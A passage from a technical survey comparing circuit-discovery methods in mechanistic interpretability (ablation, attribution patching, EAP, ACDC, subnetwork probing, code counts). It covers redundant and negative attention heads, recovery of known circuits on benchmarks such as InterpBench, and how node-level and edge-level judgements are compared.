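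| Ablation effect | How much does the output change when this part is replaced? | Units of the metric, such as logits | Yes, but not with KL divergence | Yes | In ACDC, yes; when testing parts singly, no |
| Gradient estimate | How much would the output change if the metric kept its current slope? | Units of the metric | Yes, unless the method takes absolute values | Yes | No |
| Learned mask | Is this part in a small set that reproduces the full model's output? | A number from 0 to 1 | No | Yes | Yes |
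| Code count | Does the head's output fall into categories that occur only on positive prompts? | A number or share of codes | No | No, but it needs negative prompts | No |
| Vector similarity | How much of the combined vector comes from this part? | A share from 0 to 1 | No | No | No |

In this table, KL divergence counts as a task metric, although it can be computed without a correct answer. Code counts and similarities need no task metric because they describe what a head writes. The other three measure or estimate effects on the model's output.

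### Four heads and five measures

A small made-up model illustrates how far the measures can disagree. It has four heads, A, B, N and C, which output the numbers *a*, *b*, *n* and *c*. The metric is:

$$m = \max(a, b) - n$$

On the clean prompt, *a* is 1, *b* is 0.9, *n* is 0.3 and *c* is 1, so the metric is 0.7. On the corrupted prompt, all four are 0. A and B can do the same job, N works against them, and C responds to the task but no later component uses its output.

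Ablating A lowers the metric by only 0.1, because B takes over. Ablating B alone changes nothing, but ablating both lowers the metric by 1.0. Ablating N raises it by 0.3.

Attribution patching gives A a score of −1.0, ten times its true effect. At the clean point, the metric rises one for one with *a*, and this slope doesn't reflect that B takes over once *a* drops below 0.9. B scores 0 because a small change in *b* doesn't affect the maximum. The one-step correction from Zhang and Wang would not help, since the metric has no curvature at the clean point. Their reliability ratio would be 0, which normally means an estimate is safe, but their error bounds assume a smooth metric and a maximum has a kink. The five-step version would give −0.2.

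The two kinds of EAP-IG give A different scores. Blending only A's activation gives the correct score of −0.1 if there are enough steps. Blending the prompts lowers *a* and *b* together, so *a* is always larger than *b* and A still scores −1.0. Neither version detects B.

Suppose the loss for a mask is the gap between the circuit's metric and the full model's 0.7, plus a penalty for each head the mask keeps. With a penalty of 0.1 per head, the best mask keeps A and N, which together give exactly 0.7, and drops B. With a penalty of 0.3, the best mask keeps only B, because B alone gives 0.9, which is closer to 0.7 than the 1.0 from A alone.

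Each of the four heads outputs something different on clean prompts than on corrupted ones. If each difference is large enough to change the head's code, code counts flag all four. Now suppose each head writes its number in its own direction of the residual stream. The vector-similarity formula for importance from information flow routes then gives C the same score as A.

| Head | Single ablation | Gradient estimate | Mask, cost 0.1 | Mask, cost 0.3 | Code count | Similarity |
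|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | −0.1 | −1.0 | Kept | Dropped | Flagged | 0.31 |
| B | 0 | 0 | Dropped | Kept | Flagged | 0.28 |
| N | +0.3 | +0.3 | Kept | Dropped | Flagged | 0.09 |
| C | 0 | 0 | Dropped | Dropped | Flagged | 0.31 |

A researcher choosing only one head would pick N based on the size of the ablation effect, A based on the gradient estimate, and B based on the mask with the higher penalty.

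### Redundant heads

B scores 0 only because A is working. Once A is gone, ablating B lowers the metric by 0.9. The joint effect of ablating two heads is therefore not the sum of their separate effects, and the difference is called an interaction. In the second-order expansion that Zhang and Wang use, the interaction between components *i* and *j* is:

$$\delta_i^\top H_{ij}\, \delta_j$$

Here each δ is the change in one component's activation, and *H*ᵢⱼ contains the second derivatives that involve both components. Zhang and Wang leave these terms out of their correction because the number of pairs grows with the square of the number of components. They note that the terms affect a whole circuit's performance but not the ranking of components patched one at a time.

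The Backup Name Mover Heads that Wang and colleagues found are a real example of this redundancy. Ablating one of them in the intact model has little effect, so it gets a low score. The regular heads can also score too low, because the backups make up for part of the loss. Path patching avoids the second problem by freezing the backups so they cannot respond, but it still cannot reveal the backup heads until the regular ones are removed.

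Wang and colleagues' completeness criterion, which requires a circuit to contain every node the model uses for the task, covers such cases. One way to test it is to ablate the same heads in the circuit and the full model and check that the two still behave alike. In the made-up model, the circuit of A and N is perfectly faithful, with a metric of 0.7. When A is ablated in both, the metric is still 0.6 for the full model but falls to −0.3 for the circuit. Wang and colleagues' own IOI circuit failed their hardest tests, even with the backup heads included.

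Other measures do not necessarily solve the problem. In the OR-gate test by Conmy and colleagues, ACDC and Subnetwork Probing each found only one of the two inputs, and HISP found neither.

### Mueller's argument about missed causes

Mueller (2024) argues in *Missed Causes and Ambiguous Effects* that these omissions follow from the idea of causation behind ablation. In the philosopher David Lewis's counterfactual theory, an event depends on a cause if it happens with the cause and would not have happened without it. Ablation tests the second part, whether the event would still happen without the cause.

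The theory has trouble with redundant causes. If Suzy and Billy throw rocks at a bottle at the same moment, and either rock alone would have broken it, the bottle breaks whether or not Suzy throws. The same is true of Billy, so neither throw counts as a cause under the theory. Philosophers call this overdetermination. If Suzy's rock arrives first and Billy's would have broken the bottle a moment later, they call it preemption.

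Mueller classifies backup heads as a case of preemption. A researcher can find them by ablating the components already in the circuit and looking for new ones that start to matter. Overdetermination is harder to detect because ablating components one at a time gives the researcher no starting point. For example, if *a* and *b* were both 1 in the made-up model, A and B would each score 0.

Testing every combination of components is impossible in practice, so Mueller suggests searching greedily over sets of components and using more varied data. He also agrees with Heimersheim and Nanda that researchers should test in both directions. In the made-up model, putting B's clean value into the corrupted run raises the metric from 0 to 0.9, so B is easy to find by denoising. Doing the same with C doesn't change the metric.

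Counterfactual dependence is also not always transitive. In an example that Mueller takes from the philosopher Ned Hall, a boulder rolls towards a hiker, who ducks and survives. The ducking depends on the boulder and the survival depends on the ducking, but the survival doesn't depend on the boulder, because the hiker would also have survived without it. Similarly, a component may strongly affect a later component that matters for the output, yet have little effect on the output itself.

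Whether a component counts as important depends on which output the researcher measures. Mueller tested this on an existing circuit for continuing numbered lists in Pythia-70M, a small language model. The circuit contained a layer-3 feature for continuing sequences but no edges into it, so it was unclear how the model computed that feature. Mueller kept the method and replaced the task metric with the feature's activation. The new circuit had features for specific numbers in the first layer, lists of numbers in the next and increasing sequences in the one after. It also had features for numbers in citations, which may reflect the dataset more than the behaviour.

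Mueller argues that missing a few components matters, even in so large a search, because models may store some kinds of information more redundantly than others. The omissions would then bias the results instead of merely leaving them incomplete. He also answers the likely objection that these puzzles concern all-or-nothing causes, while effects in a neural network come in degrees. He replies that a redundant component's effect can still be too small to notice, and that thresholds turn effects of any size back into yes-or-no answers.

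He damages the argument more by conceding that, when he wrote, nobody had demonstrated simultaneous overdetermination in a large language model, although backup heads were already a known example of preemption in language models. When several components push the output the same way, their effects usually add up, so single ablations would detect each one. It is therefore unclear how often single ablations miss simultaneous causes in practice.

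### Heads that respond but have no effect

Head C, by contrast, has no influence on the answer, but code counts and similarity both rate it highly because its output tracks the task closely. Mueller rejects theories that define causes by regular association instead of counterfactuals because they let in false positives of this kind. He also says that Ferrando and Voita's similarity scores are not guaranteed to find the components that cause the behaviour.

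O'Neill and Bui tested their circuits by ablating everything outside them, but this could not have detected a head like C. In the made-up model, a circuit of A, N and C gives 0.7, the same as A and N alone. The test can show that a circuit is missing something important, but not that every head in it is useful. The unexplained heads in layers 10 and 11 of O'Neill and Bui's Greater-Than circuit could be like C.

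Association does have an advantage with redundancy, because code counts are high for B. They are also high for C, so a high code count with an ablation effect of 0 is ambiguous. A researcher can tell the two cases apart by ablating A and testing again, since B then has an effect and C does not. Code counts are therefore more useful for choosing what to ablate than as a replacement for ablation.

### Heads that oppose the right answer

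A and N both affect the metric, but in opposite directions. HISP removes that difference by taking the absolute value of each effect, and KL divergence, which is never negative, removes it too. Learned masks and code counts have no sign.

In GPT-2 small, the Negative Name Mover Heads (head 7 in layer 10 and head 10 in layer 11) play N's role on IOI. Wang and colleagues checked what each head would write if it attended fully to a name. After they reversed the sign of the output, the name was among the top five predicted tokens 98% of the time, compared with 12% for an average head. They speculate that lowering the names' logits helps the model hedge, which limits the penalty in training when its guess is wrong.

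Signed EAP scores separate Name Mover Heads from Negative Name Mover Heads. Syed and colleagues sorted the scores by the kind of head each edge comes from. Edges from Name Mover Heads had mostly negative scores, since ablating them lowers the logit difference, while edges from Negative Name Mover Heads had mostly positive scores. Scores for edges from the Previous Token, Duplicate Token, Induction and S-Inhibition Heads centred on zero, so the sign is most informative for heads close to the output.

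ACDC has difficulty finding negative heads because of its removal rule. With logit difference as the metric, it removes an edge if doing so lowers performance by less than the threshold. Removing a negative head's edge usually raises performance, so ACDC removes it at any positive threshold. As a result, Conmy and colleagues never recovered the Negative Name Mover Heads when they used logit difference on IOI.

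Even with KL divergence, ACDC found the negative heads only at a very low threshold. This metric penalises overconfidence, but sometimes only slightly. Suppose there are only two possible answers and the full model's logit difference is 3. Lowering it to 2 gives a divergence of 0.031, while raising it to 4 gives only 0.017. This asymmetry may partly explain why ACDC needs such a low threshold to find these heads.

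O'Neill and Bui say a key advantage of their method over ACDC is that it finds both of these heads and one of the Previous Token Heads. But their circuit also includes extra heads, with at least 14 of its 40 outside the reference circuit. Code counts can flag a negative head, but only a signed measure can establish that it is negative.

Whether such heads belong in the circuit depends on the purpose of the analysis. A researcher who wants a small set of heads that can perform IOI can leave them out and get a larger logit difference. But they are needed to explain how GPT-2 small behaves on IOI, including why it gives the right name an average probability of only 49%. Hanna and colleagues want this kind of explanation, so they choose edges by absolute score, although signed scores would give circuits that perform better.

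High performance can therefore be a sign that a circuit is missing important components. Hanna and colleagues found a circuit for naming a word's category that matched the full model's performance, which even circuits from exact edge patching did not. They caution that it may have done so by leaving out important heads that work against the right answer. In an induction task, Conmy and colleagues found that circuits performed better with zero ablation than with corrupted activations. They suspect that zero ablation disabled the opposing components more thoroughly.

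### Comparing scores, rankings and verdicts

Raw scores are comparable only when they estimate the same quantity. A's exact effect of −0.1 and its gradient estimate of −1.0 both describe the change in the same metric after the same ablation, so the difference of 0.9 is the error in the gradient estimate. A code score of 0.5 and a mask value of 0.5 are different quantities, so the matching numbers don't show that the two methods agree.

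Thresholds are even less comparable, and the numbers below don't show whether one method is stricter than another. For their example circuits, Syed and colleagues used EAP thresholds of 0.077 on IOI, 0.244 on Docstring and 0.009 on Greater-Than. The first two are in logits and the third is a difference in probability. Subnetwork Probing has no threshold of this kind, so Conmy and colleagues instead varied the weight on its sparsity term from 0.01 to 250. O'Neill and Bui's thresholds apply to the output of a softmax.

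Comparing rankings avoids the problem of units, but the researcher first has to decide how to treat signs. In the made-up model, ranking heads by the absolute size of the ablation effect puts N first, then A, then B and C tied. Ranking them by how much ablation lowers the metric puts A first, then B and C tied, then N. Ties are also a problem, because if all four heads have the same code count, the count can't rank them.

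Researchers can also compare which heads the methods select, if each selects the same number. When each selects two, the ablation effect, the gradient estimate and the mask with the lower penalty all give A and N, while similarity gives A and C. The first three give the same list, even though two of them differ tenfold in the importance they assign to A. O'Neill and Bui's argument supports this kind of comparison. But a comparison of their 40-head IOI circuit with ACDC's nine-head one would mostly reflect the difference in size between the circuits.

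### How well estimates match exact effects

Gradient methods and exact patching are meant to measure the same quantity, so researchers can check directly how well they agree. *Do Vision-Language-Action Models Understand Instructions?* (2026) made this comparison for two models that turn images and instructions into robot actions. The results differed greatly between the two models, but the rank correlations it also reports were similar.

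| Source | Model and parts | Estimate | Correlation with exact patching |
|---|---|---|---|
| Syed and colleagues | Docstring model, edges | EAP | About 0.52 |
| Hanna and colleagues | GPT-2 small, edges | EAP-IG | Above 0.8 on all six tasks |
| Rezaei Jafari and colleagues | GPT-2 Large, MLP outputs | Attribution patching | 0.006 |
| Rezaei Jafari and colleagues | GPT-2 Large, MLP outputs | RelP | 0.956 |
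| *Do Vision-Language-Action Models Understand Instructions?* | GR00T N1.7, layers | Attribution patching | 0.946 |
| *Do Vision-Language-Action Models Understand Instructions?* | π0.5, layers | Attribution patching | 0.089 |

The same method can be almost exact in one model and useless in another, so a good result in GPT-2 small is weak evidence that the method will work in a different architecture. In π0.5, leaving out one type of perturbation improved the estimated order of the layers a little, raising the rank correlation from 0.097 to 0.251, but the estimated effect sizes were still wrong, with the ordinary correlation staying at about 0.1.

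Syed and colleagues also fitted a line to their Docstring scores and took its slope of 0.531 as a sign that EAP makes effects look about twice as large as they are. But the slope of an ordinary regression line equals the correlation multiplied by the ratio of the two standard deviations. With a correlation of 0.52, the slope would be 0.52 even if both sets of scores had the same standard deviation. Random error could therefore explain most of the result, although EAP clearly overestimated some individual edges.

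An ordinary correlation depends heavily on the few edges with large effects. Kendall's rank correlation counts how many pairs of edges are in the same order under both measures, and treats every pair equally. GPT-2 small's 32,491 edges form about 528 million pairs, and only 1,225 of them are between two of the top 50 edges. This helps explain why EAP-IG had the higher ordinary correlation in Hanna and colleagues' experiments while plain EAP had the higher Kendall correlation. For this reason, they consider the Kendall figure misleading.

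A researcher can check the estimates in a new model by patching a few components exactly. *Correcting Attribution Patching with a Few Exact Measurements* (2026) tests whether the errors on those components can be used to correct the estimates for the rest, after accounting for the extra computation the exact measurements require.

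## How well do the methods recover circuits that are already known?

One way to test whether a method finds the right circuit is to run it on a task whose circuit is already known and measure how much of that circuit it finds. The known circuit is either one that analysts published or one that researchers built into a model. This test is more direct than checking agreement with exact patching, which shows that a method estimates ablation effects well but not that it finds the right circuit, because exact patching can itself miss redundant heads.

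### The ACDC test

Conmy and colleagues treated finding a circuit as a classification problem. Edges in the published circuit are positives and all other edges are negatives, so a perfect method would keep exactly the positives. They compared ACDC, HISP and SP on IOI, Docstring, Greater-Than and two tasks for small Tracr models. One Tracr model computes the share of tokens so far that are "x", and the other reverses a list. In *Tracr*, Lindner, Kramar and colleagues (2023) had proposed using compiled models like these as a ground truth for interpretability methods because their structure is known.

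Each method has a setting that controls the size of the circuit: the threshold in ACDC, the sparsity weight in SP and the number of components kept in HISP. Each value of the setting produces a circuit, which gives one point on the ROC plot. With ACDC and SP, some circuits are worse than others on both true and false positives. Conmy and colleagues leave these out of the curve. Between the remaining points, they pessimistically keep the true-positive rate at the lower point's value until the false-positive rate reaches that of the next point.

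Suppose a method returns one circuit with 50% of the positives and 1% of the negatives, and another with 90% of the positives and 10% of the negatives. Pessimistic segments give an AUC of 0.09 × 0.5 + 0.9 × 0.9 = 0.855, while straight lines give 0.92. If the method returned only the empty circuit and the whole model, pessimistic segments would give an AUC of 0, while a straight line would give 0.5. An AUC below 0.5 in this test may therefore mean that a method returned few useful circuits, rather than that it ranks edges worse than chance.

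These are the AUCs with corrupted activations. The metric is KL divergence for the three language tasks and distance from the correct output for the Tracr tasks:

| Task | ACDC, edges | HISP, edges | SP, edges | ACDC, nodes | HISP, nodes | SP, nodes |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Docstring | 0.982 | 0.805 | 0.937 | 0.950 | 0.881 | 0.928 |
| Greater-Than | 0.853 | 0.693 | 0.806 | 0.890 | 0.642 | 0.827 |
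| IOI | 0.869 | 0.789 | 0.823 | 0.880 | 0.668 | 0.842 |
| Tracr, share of "x" | 0.679 | 0.679 | 0.525 | 0.750 | 0.909 | 0.818 |
| Tracr, reversal | 0.200 | 0.577 | 0.193 | 0.312 | 0.750 | 0.375 |

ACDC performs best on all three language tasks, for both nodes and edges. The node columns are a fairer comparison for HISP and SP, which score nodes, so their results must be converted to get edges. HISP's results with KL divergence are hard to interpret because its formula uses gradients from the clean run, where the gradient of KL divergence is 0.

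ACDC's lead depends heavily on the metric and the ablation. The next table gives its AUC on edges under each combination:

| Task | KL, corrupted activations | Task metric, corrupted activations | KL, zeros | Task metric, zeros |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Docstring | 0.982 | 0.972 | 0.906 | 0.929 |
| Greater-Than | 0.853 | 0.461 | 0.701 | 0.491 |
| IOI | 0.869 | 0.589 | 0.539 | 0.447 |
| Tracr, share of "x" | – | 0.679 | – | 1.000 |
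| Tracr, reversal | – | 0.200 | – | 1.000 |

With task metrics and corrupted activations, ACDC leads the other two methods only on Docstring edges. O'Neill and Bui's code counts achieve higher node AUCs than ACDC on IOI and Greater-Than when ACDC uses task metrics, but lower node AUCs on all three tasks when it uses KL divergence.

With KL divergence, zero ablation lowered ACDC's AUC on edges for every language task, and it lowered SP's even more. On Greater-Than, SP's AUC fell from 0.806 to 0.163. But only zero ablation allowed perfect recovery of the Tracr circuits, and with it, ACDC recovered them perfectly at any threshold above 0. This is probably because most activations in a compiled model are already 0, so zeroing an unused connection changes nothing. With corrupted activations, Conmy and colleagues also had to scramble the model's position signals. Otherwise, a component that reads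 only positions would look unimportant, because it behaves the same way on any two lists of equal length.

Running the methods on networks with shuffled weights tests them without a reference circuit, because these networks have no real circuit to find. With zero ablation, HISP and SP could still find subgraphs that scored well, which suggests that these methods are somewhat more prone to finding circuits that don't exist.

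### EAP on the same test

Syed and colleagues compared EAP with ACDC on the three language tasks. EAP with task metrics had the highest AUC on two tasks, and ACDC with KL divergence had the highest on the third. They concluded that EAP outperforms ACDC, partly because it needs much less computation.

Only six edges outside the IOI circuit, out of more than 30,000, scored above 0.25 or below −0.25. On Docstring, running ACDC's exact tests on the edges that EAP had kept gave better results than EAP alone.

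The result is surprising because EAP only approximates the kind of ablation that ACDC performs, and the approximation is poor on Docstring. But three tasks are a small sample, and both methods were judged by how well they matched circuits that people had identified. Syed and colleagues note that such circuits are imperfect, which adds noise to the comparison.

### When the published circuit is wrong

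The Docstring circuit is the clearest example of a flawed reference. The version that Heimersheim and Janiak tested in 2023 has eight heads, two of which, L0H2 and L0H4 (heads 2 and 4 in the first layer), had been added by hand. When Conmy and colleagues ran ACDC on the task, it recovered five of the eight heads, missing L0H2, L0H4 and L1H2. They concluded that the first two are not relevant on Docstring prompts and removed them from their reference. Heimersheim co-wrote both analyses, so the change is partly a correction of his own work. The third omitted head, L1H2, has a minor supporting role, and ACDC found it at lower thresholds.

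ACDC also found L1H0, a head missing from the eight-head circuit. Heimersheim and Janiak had added it later to improve performance but had not worked out where it belonged.

Mistakes like these can make a good method look bad. Suppose the eight-head circuit is the reference, and a method ranks the six useful heads first and the two irrelevant ones, L0H2 and L0H4, last. A random head in the circuit outranks a random head outside it six times in eight, so the method's AUC is 0.75. A method that wrongly ranked L0H2 and L0H4 above every head outside the circuit, along with the six useful heads, would get an AUC of 1.

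Even the corrected reference performs poorly by itself. Conmy and colleagues ran several Docstring circuits with everything else corrupted:

| Circuit | Edges | Logit difference | KL divergence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full model | 1,377 | 0.48 | 0 |
| Reference circuit | 37 | −1.6 | 1.1 |
| Eight published heads with all their connections | 464 | −0.62 | 0.83 |
| ACDC, using KL, threshold 0.095 | 34 | −1.7 | 1.2 |
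| ACDC, using logit difference, threshold 0.067 | 98 | 0.32 | 0.67 |
| ACDC, using KL, threshold 0.005 | 258 | 0.58 | 0.33 |

On average, the reference circuit gives a wrong argument a higher logit than the right one. The ACDC circuit most similar to it makes the same error, while the two larger ACDC circuits give the right argument the higher logit. The extra edges that restore the correct behaviour count as false positives when circuits are scored against this reference.

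The published Greater-Than circuit includes every earlier connection into the queries of certain middle-layer heads. Those connections would have made up more than half of the reference circuit's edges, so Conmy and colleagues kept only the ones from early MLPs. This choice affects every method's AUC on the task, though it has little to do with how well any of them works.

### Models with built-in circuits

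Testing methods on models whose circuits are known by design avoids doubtful references. Tracr models have such circuits, but most of their weights and activations are 0, unlike those of ordinary transformers. *InterpBench* (Gupta, Arcuschin and colleagues, 2024) instead trained new transformers to contain the circuits of Tracr models. The full collection has 86 models, including one with a simplified IOI circuit.

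Their method extends interchange intervention training (IIT), which Geiger and colleagues had introduced. An interchange intervention is activation patching with two ordinary inputs. The model processes a base input, while one component gets the activation it would have on a source input. Training works as follows:

1. Match each component in the Tracr circuit with a component in the same layer of the new transformer. The new transformer has up to four heads per layer, so some heads are left unmatched.
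2. Make the same interchange in a matched pair of components, and train the new model to give the same output as the Tracr model.
3. Make an interchange in an unmatched component, and penalise the new model if its output differs from the correct answer for the base input.
4. Train the new model to give correct answers without any interchange.

IIT lacks the third step, which is what makes the new version "strict" (SIIT). If *H* is the Tracr model, *L* the new model, *b* the base input and *s* the source input, the two interchange losses are:

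$$\text{loss}_{\text{IIT}} = \sum_{b,s} \text{Loss}\big(H(b \mid V \leftarrow s),\; L(b \mid \Pi(V) \leftarrow s)\big)$$

$$\text{loss}_{\text{strict}} = \sum_{b,s} \text{Loss}\big(y_b,\; L(b \mid U \leftarrow s)\big)$$

Here *V* is a component of the Tracr model, Π(*V*) is its match in the new model, *U* is an unmatched component, and *y_b* is the correct answer for *b*. The arrow means that the component gets its activation from *s*.

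The extra loss matters, for example, when nodes outside the intended circuit cancel each other out. Suppose the task is to compute 3*x* + 2 and the circuit should be a single node. A trained model might have one node that outputs 3*x* + 2 and two others that output *x* and −*x*. The total is right, and interchanging the matched node also gives the right result, so IIT does not penalise the model. But patching either of the other nodes changes the answer, so both belong to the model's real circuit, and the strict loss penalises the model for this.

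Gupta and colleagues trained their 16 main models until they passed every interchange test on held-out inputs. Components outside the circuit can still add a constant to the output, because swapping a constant for itself changes nothing. Mean ablation confirmed that only the circuit's components mattered, but zero ablation also found effects from components outside it. Gupta and colleagues acknowledge that the built-in circuits may not be entirely correct, though zero ablation is known to be unreliable.

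On these 16 models, ACDC had significantly higher AUCs on edges than plain EAP and both versions of SP (one that masks nodes and one that masks edges). Against the node version, the effect size was 0.74, meaning that ACDC's AUC on one randomly chosen model would be higher than SP's on another about 74% of the time. EAP-IG was not significantly different from ACDC. Gupta and colleagues take this to mean that the two are equally good, but with only 16 models, the test could easily have missed a modest difference.

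This reverses the ranking of EAP and ACDC that Syed and colleagues found, and the training method may be one reason. Gupta and colleagues found very small gradients in their models, possibly because they had trained the models to perfection. Small gradients would hurt EAP and SP but not ACDC, which doesn't use gradients. EAP's failure may therefore be weak evidence about how it performs on language models, which nobody trains to perfection.

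The built-in circuits are also tiny. The 84 examined in *Can Language Model Agents be Helpful Circuit Explainers in Mechanistic Interpretability?* (Khan, Kohli and colleagues, 2026) have an average of 1.94 components (heads and MLPs), ranging from 1 to 10, while the IOI reference has 26 heads. Each model also performs only one task, so a method never has to separate one circuit from many others. Gupta and colleagues regard the benchmark as a minimum standard because a method that fails on such simple models is unlikely to succeed on larger ones.

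### Does overlap predict faithfulness?

A method could find most of a correct circuit and still miss the connection that makes it work. Hanna and colleagues tested this with EAP in GPT-2 small. The smallest EAP circuit that contained at least 90% of the nodes in the published IOI circuit had a faithfulness of 0%, and the equivalent circuit for Greater-Than had only 51%.

The result was similar for subject–verb agreement, where the reference was instead the circuit found by exact patching. At about 250 edges, EAP's circuit overlapped with this reference more than EAP-IG's did but was far less faithful. EAP's circuit lacked the crucial edge from the token vectors to the first MLP, and an overlap score gives that edge the same weight as any other.

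Hanna and colleagues also compared circuits across tasks. If a model solves two tasks in the same way, the circuit for one should also work on the other. They used their original six tasks and three close relatives, two of them variants of Greater-Than and one that reverses the capital-to-country task. The test had three steps:

1. For each task, find the smallest circuit that is at least 85% faithful.
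2. For each pair of circuits, divide the number of nodes they share by the number that appear in either. Do the same for edges.
3. Run each circuit on every other task and measure its faithfulness there.

For example, circuits with 40 and 50 nodes that share 30 have 60 nodes between them, so their overlap is 0.5.

Overlap and faithfulness were strongly correlated (0.86 for nodes and 0.83 for edges). Node overlap alone explained 74% of the variation in faithfulness, and adding edge overlap did not raise that figure. But much of the correlation comes from the contrast between most pairs of tasks, which had little overlap and almost no shared faithfulness, and the Greater-Than variants, which had a lot of both.

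In between, overlap was a poor guide:

| Circuit | Tested on | Node overlap | Faithfulness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Naming a word's category | Naming a capital's country | 0.58 | 0.61 |
| Naming a capital's country | Naming a word's category | 0.58 | 0.20 |
| Greater-Than with prices | Greater-Than with number sequences | 0.64 | High |
| Greater-Than with number sequences | Greater-Than with prices | 0.64 | High |

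Two circuits may differ in how faithful each is on the other's task, which a symmetric measure like overlap can't show. The circuit for word categories is much larger than most of the others, so it can contain most of what another task needs, but not vice versa. Hanna and colleagues therefore tried measuring the share of one circuit's parts that the other also contains, which depends on the direction of comparison. This measure captured the word-category case but overestimated the similarity of other pairs, including Greater-Than and word categories.

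Overlap may still help check completeness, because comparing a faithful circuit with a reference would reveal components the circuit lacks. But the reference must be trustworthy, and Hanna and colleagues doubt that circuits found by hand are reliable enough.

### Training a network to recognise circuits

Known circuits can also serve as training data. Graph Circuit Learning (GCL), which Tan, Maynard and colleagues presented in November 2026, trains one network on many models with built-in circuits and then applies that network to models outside the training set. ACDC, EAP and SP start from scratch on each model.

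GCL is a graph neural network, in which connected units exchange information (message passing). In the version that Tan and colleagues selected, each unit represents one edge of the transformer, and two units are connected if one edge leads into the other. Each unit receives the sending component's clean and corrupted activations, the vectors these activations deliver to the receiving component, and gradients from the clean run. The network then scores how likely each edge is to belong to the circuit. Message passing lets an edge's score depend on other edges, which matters when the effects of two edges interact.

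Tan and colleagues trained GCL on 25 cases, each pairing a model with a task, and tested it on 16 others. Its median AUC on edges was 0.946, with the middle half of the cases between 0.841 and 0.980. Without message passing, the median was 0.926. They also adapted PGExplainer, a method for explaining graph neural networks, which trains a mask for each case without using known circuits. Its median was 0.950. EAP-IG scored higher than both GCL and the adapted PGExplainer.

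These AUCs come from circuits at ten fixed sizes. When Tan and colleagues swept every available threshold instead, the ranking changed and ACDC came first. The other columns in the table below show results from a stricter test, in which each method may keep no more edges than the true circuit has. Precision is the share of kept edges that belong to the circuit, and recall is the share of the circuit's edges that the method keeps. All figures are medians.

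| Method | AUC, all thresholds | Precision | Recall |
|---|---|---|---|
| ACDC | 0.979 | 0.708 | 0.562 |
| EAP-IG | 0.975 | 0.583 | 0.583 |
| EAP | 0.960 | 0.600 | 0.586 |
| GCL | 0.945 | 0.534 | 0.462 |
| PGExplainer | 0.887 | 0.500 | 0.487 |
| SP, edge version | 0.855 | 0.500 | 0.473 |

At the true size, GCL typically finds less than half of the circuit, and almost half of the edges it keeps are wrong. Its AUC can still be high because the median circuit contains only 5.7% of the model's edges. Ranking most of the other 94% below the circuit's edges is enough for a good AUC, even if a few wrong edges are at the top. Plain EAP does well here, with an AUC close to ACDC's, so its poor result in the original InterpBench comparison may depend partly on the choice of models or the evaluation procedure.

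GCL's circuits also preserve the model's behaviour less well. On *MIB*'s measure of distance from the full model's performance, where lower is better, GCL averaged 0.179, ACDC 0.043 and the edge version of SP 0.047. GCL learns to match labels, while SP trains its masks to preserve the model's output.

GCL's training data are also limited. After merging each head's query, key and value connections, Tan and colleagues excluded 48 InterpBench cases whose circuits duplicated those of eight others. They trained models for 30 more tasks, but only eight passed their checks. The 25 training cases fall into seven groups of related programs or circuits, and the largest training graph has 262 edges. Tan and colleagues did not test GCL on an ordinary language model, and training it on such models would require reference circuits that researchers do not yet have.

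## Can a judgement about nodes be compared with a judgement about edges?

ACDC returns edges, HISP and SP score nodes, and the code method returns heads. Researchers have to convert some of these results from one kind to another before they can put the methods' AUCs in one table. O'Neill and Bui defend their comparison with ACDC in an appendix.

They argue that although the two methods judge importance differently, both end with a yes or no for each head. The published circuits for IOI, Greater-Than and Docstring are also largely defined by their heads, so a researcher can check both methods' answers against the same list of heads.

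This is a good argument for comparing methods by their results, as a hospital can compare how often a blood test and a scan lead to the right diagnosis even though they measure different things. Zhang and colleagues compared SCA with EAP this way. They converted EAP's edge scores into head scores, ranked all 144 heads by each method, and compared the rankings with the 26 heads in the IOI reference circuit. Their summary measure, average precision, is the mean of the precision at each rank where a reference head appears. If a circuit has two heads and a method ranks them first and third, the precision is 1 at rank one and 2/3 at rank three, so the average precision is 0.83. A random ranking of the 144 heads would score about 0.18.

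Two methods can agree about every head and still disagree about the connections between them, so agreement about heads does not make their scores equivalent. Suppose heads A and B are in one layer, C and D are in the next, and in the true circuit A feeds C and B feeds D. A method that reports A feeding D and B feeding C identifies all four heads correctly but gets every connection between them wrong. *Are We Recovering Mechanisms?* (Geng, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) points out that a mask over nodes cannot distinguish circuits like these.

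O'Neill and Bui explain that ACDC works on edges to capture how heads in later layers build on the outputs of earlier ones. Comparing only heads does not test that part of ACDC's result.

### Two meanings of "edge-level"

The edge-level version of the code method uses pairs of heads only to score individual heads, and it does not return edges. O'Neill and Bui describe its aim as predicting which attention heads are part of a circuit.

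Not every pair of heads corresponds to an edge. One illustration of the procedure uses a one-layer transformer with six heads, which has 15 pairs of heads but no edges between them because all the heads are in the same layer. In GPT-2 small, 792 of the 10,296 pairs are within a layer and so have no edge. The other 9,504 correspond one-to-one with the possible edges between heads in the simpler graph that does not split heads into query, key and value.

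Even when an edge could join two heads, their codes may occur together because both heads respond to the same earlier signal. For example, two S-Inhibition Heads in different layers could both use the Induction Heads' output without either using the other's.

A real edge-level test of the code method would rank those 9,504 pairs by co-occurrence count and compare the ranking with the head-to-head edges in a reference circuit. The counts have no direction, but the order of the layers would give each pair one. The published edge-level AUC comes from a different test, because the method turns the pairs into head scores first.

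### Which labels did ACDC's edge-level AUC use?

O'Neill and Bui's edge-level comparison almost certainly uses an AUC over edges for ACDC and an AUC over heads for the code method. They do not state which labels they used for ACDC. Their appendix suggests heads, because it describes the final output of both methods as a predicted circuit of attention heads. But their ACDC figures with task metrics and corrupted activations (0.589 for IOI, for example) exactly match the edge-level AUCs that Conmy and colleagues published, which used edges as labels.

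On IOI, ACDC scores 0.589 at separating 1,041 edges from 31,882 others, and the code method scores 0.840 at separating 26 heads from 118 others. The higher score is not evidence that the code method is better at finding connections.

The node-level figures, 0.777 for ACDC and 0.853 for the code method, fit the argument better, but the two methods may not cover the same nodes. The code method scores only whole heads. The graph Conmy and colleagues use also contains MLPs and splits heads into query, key and value, and they do not specify in their description of the node-level test whether they merged or removed any of these.

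HISP's results illustrate how much the labels can matter. HISP ranks only nodes, so its node and edge AUCs come from the same ranking. With task metrics, switching from node labels to edge labels raises its AUC on IOI from 0.728 to 0.836 but lowers it on Docstring from 0.889 to 0.821.

### Four conversion rules

Researchers use at least four rules to convert between nodes and edges. Each rests on an assumption that may be false for a particular circuit.

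| Rule | Direction | Example | Assumption |
|---|---|---|---|
| Keep every edge between two retained nodes | Nodes to edges | Conmy and colleagues, for SP and HISP | Selected components use every available connection between them |
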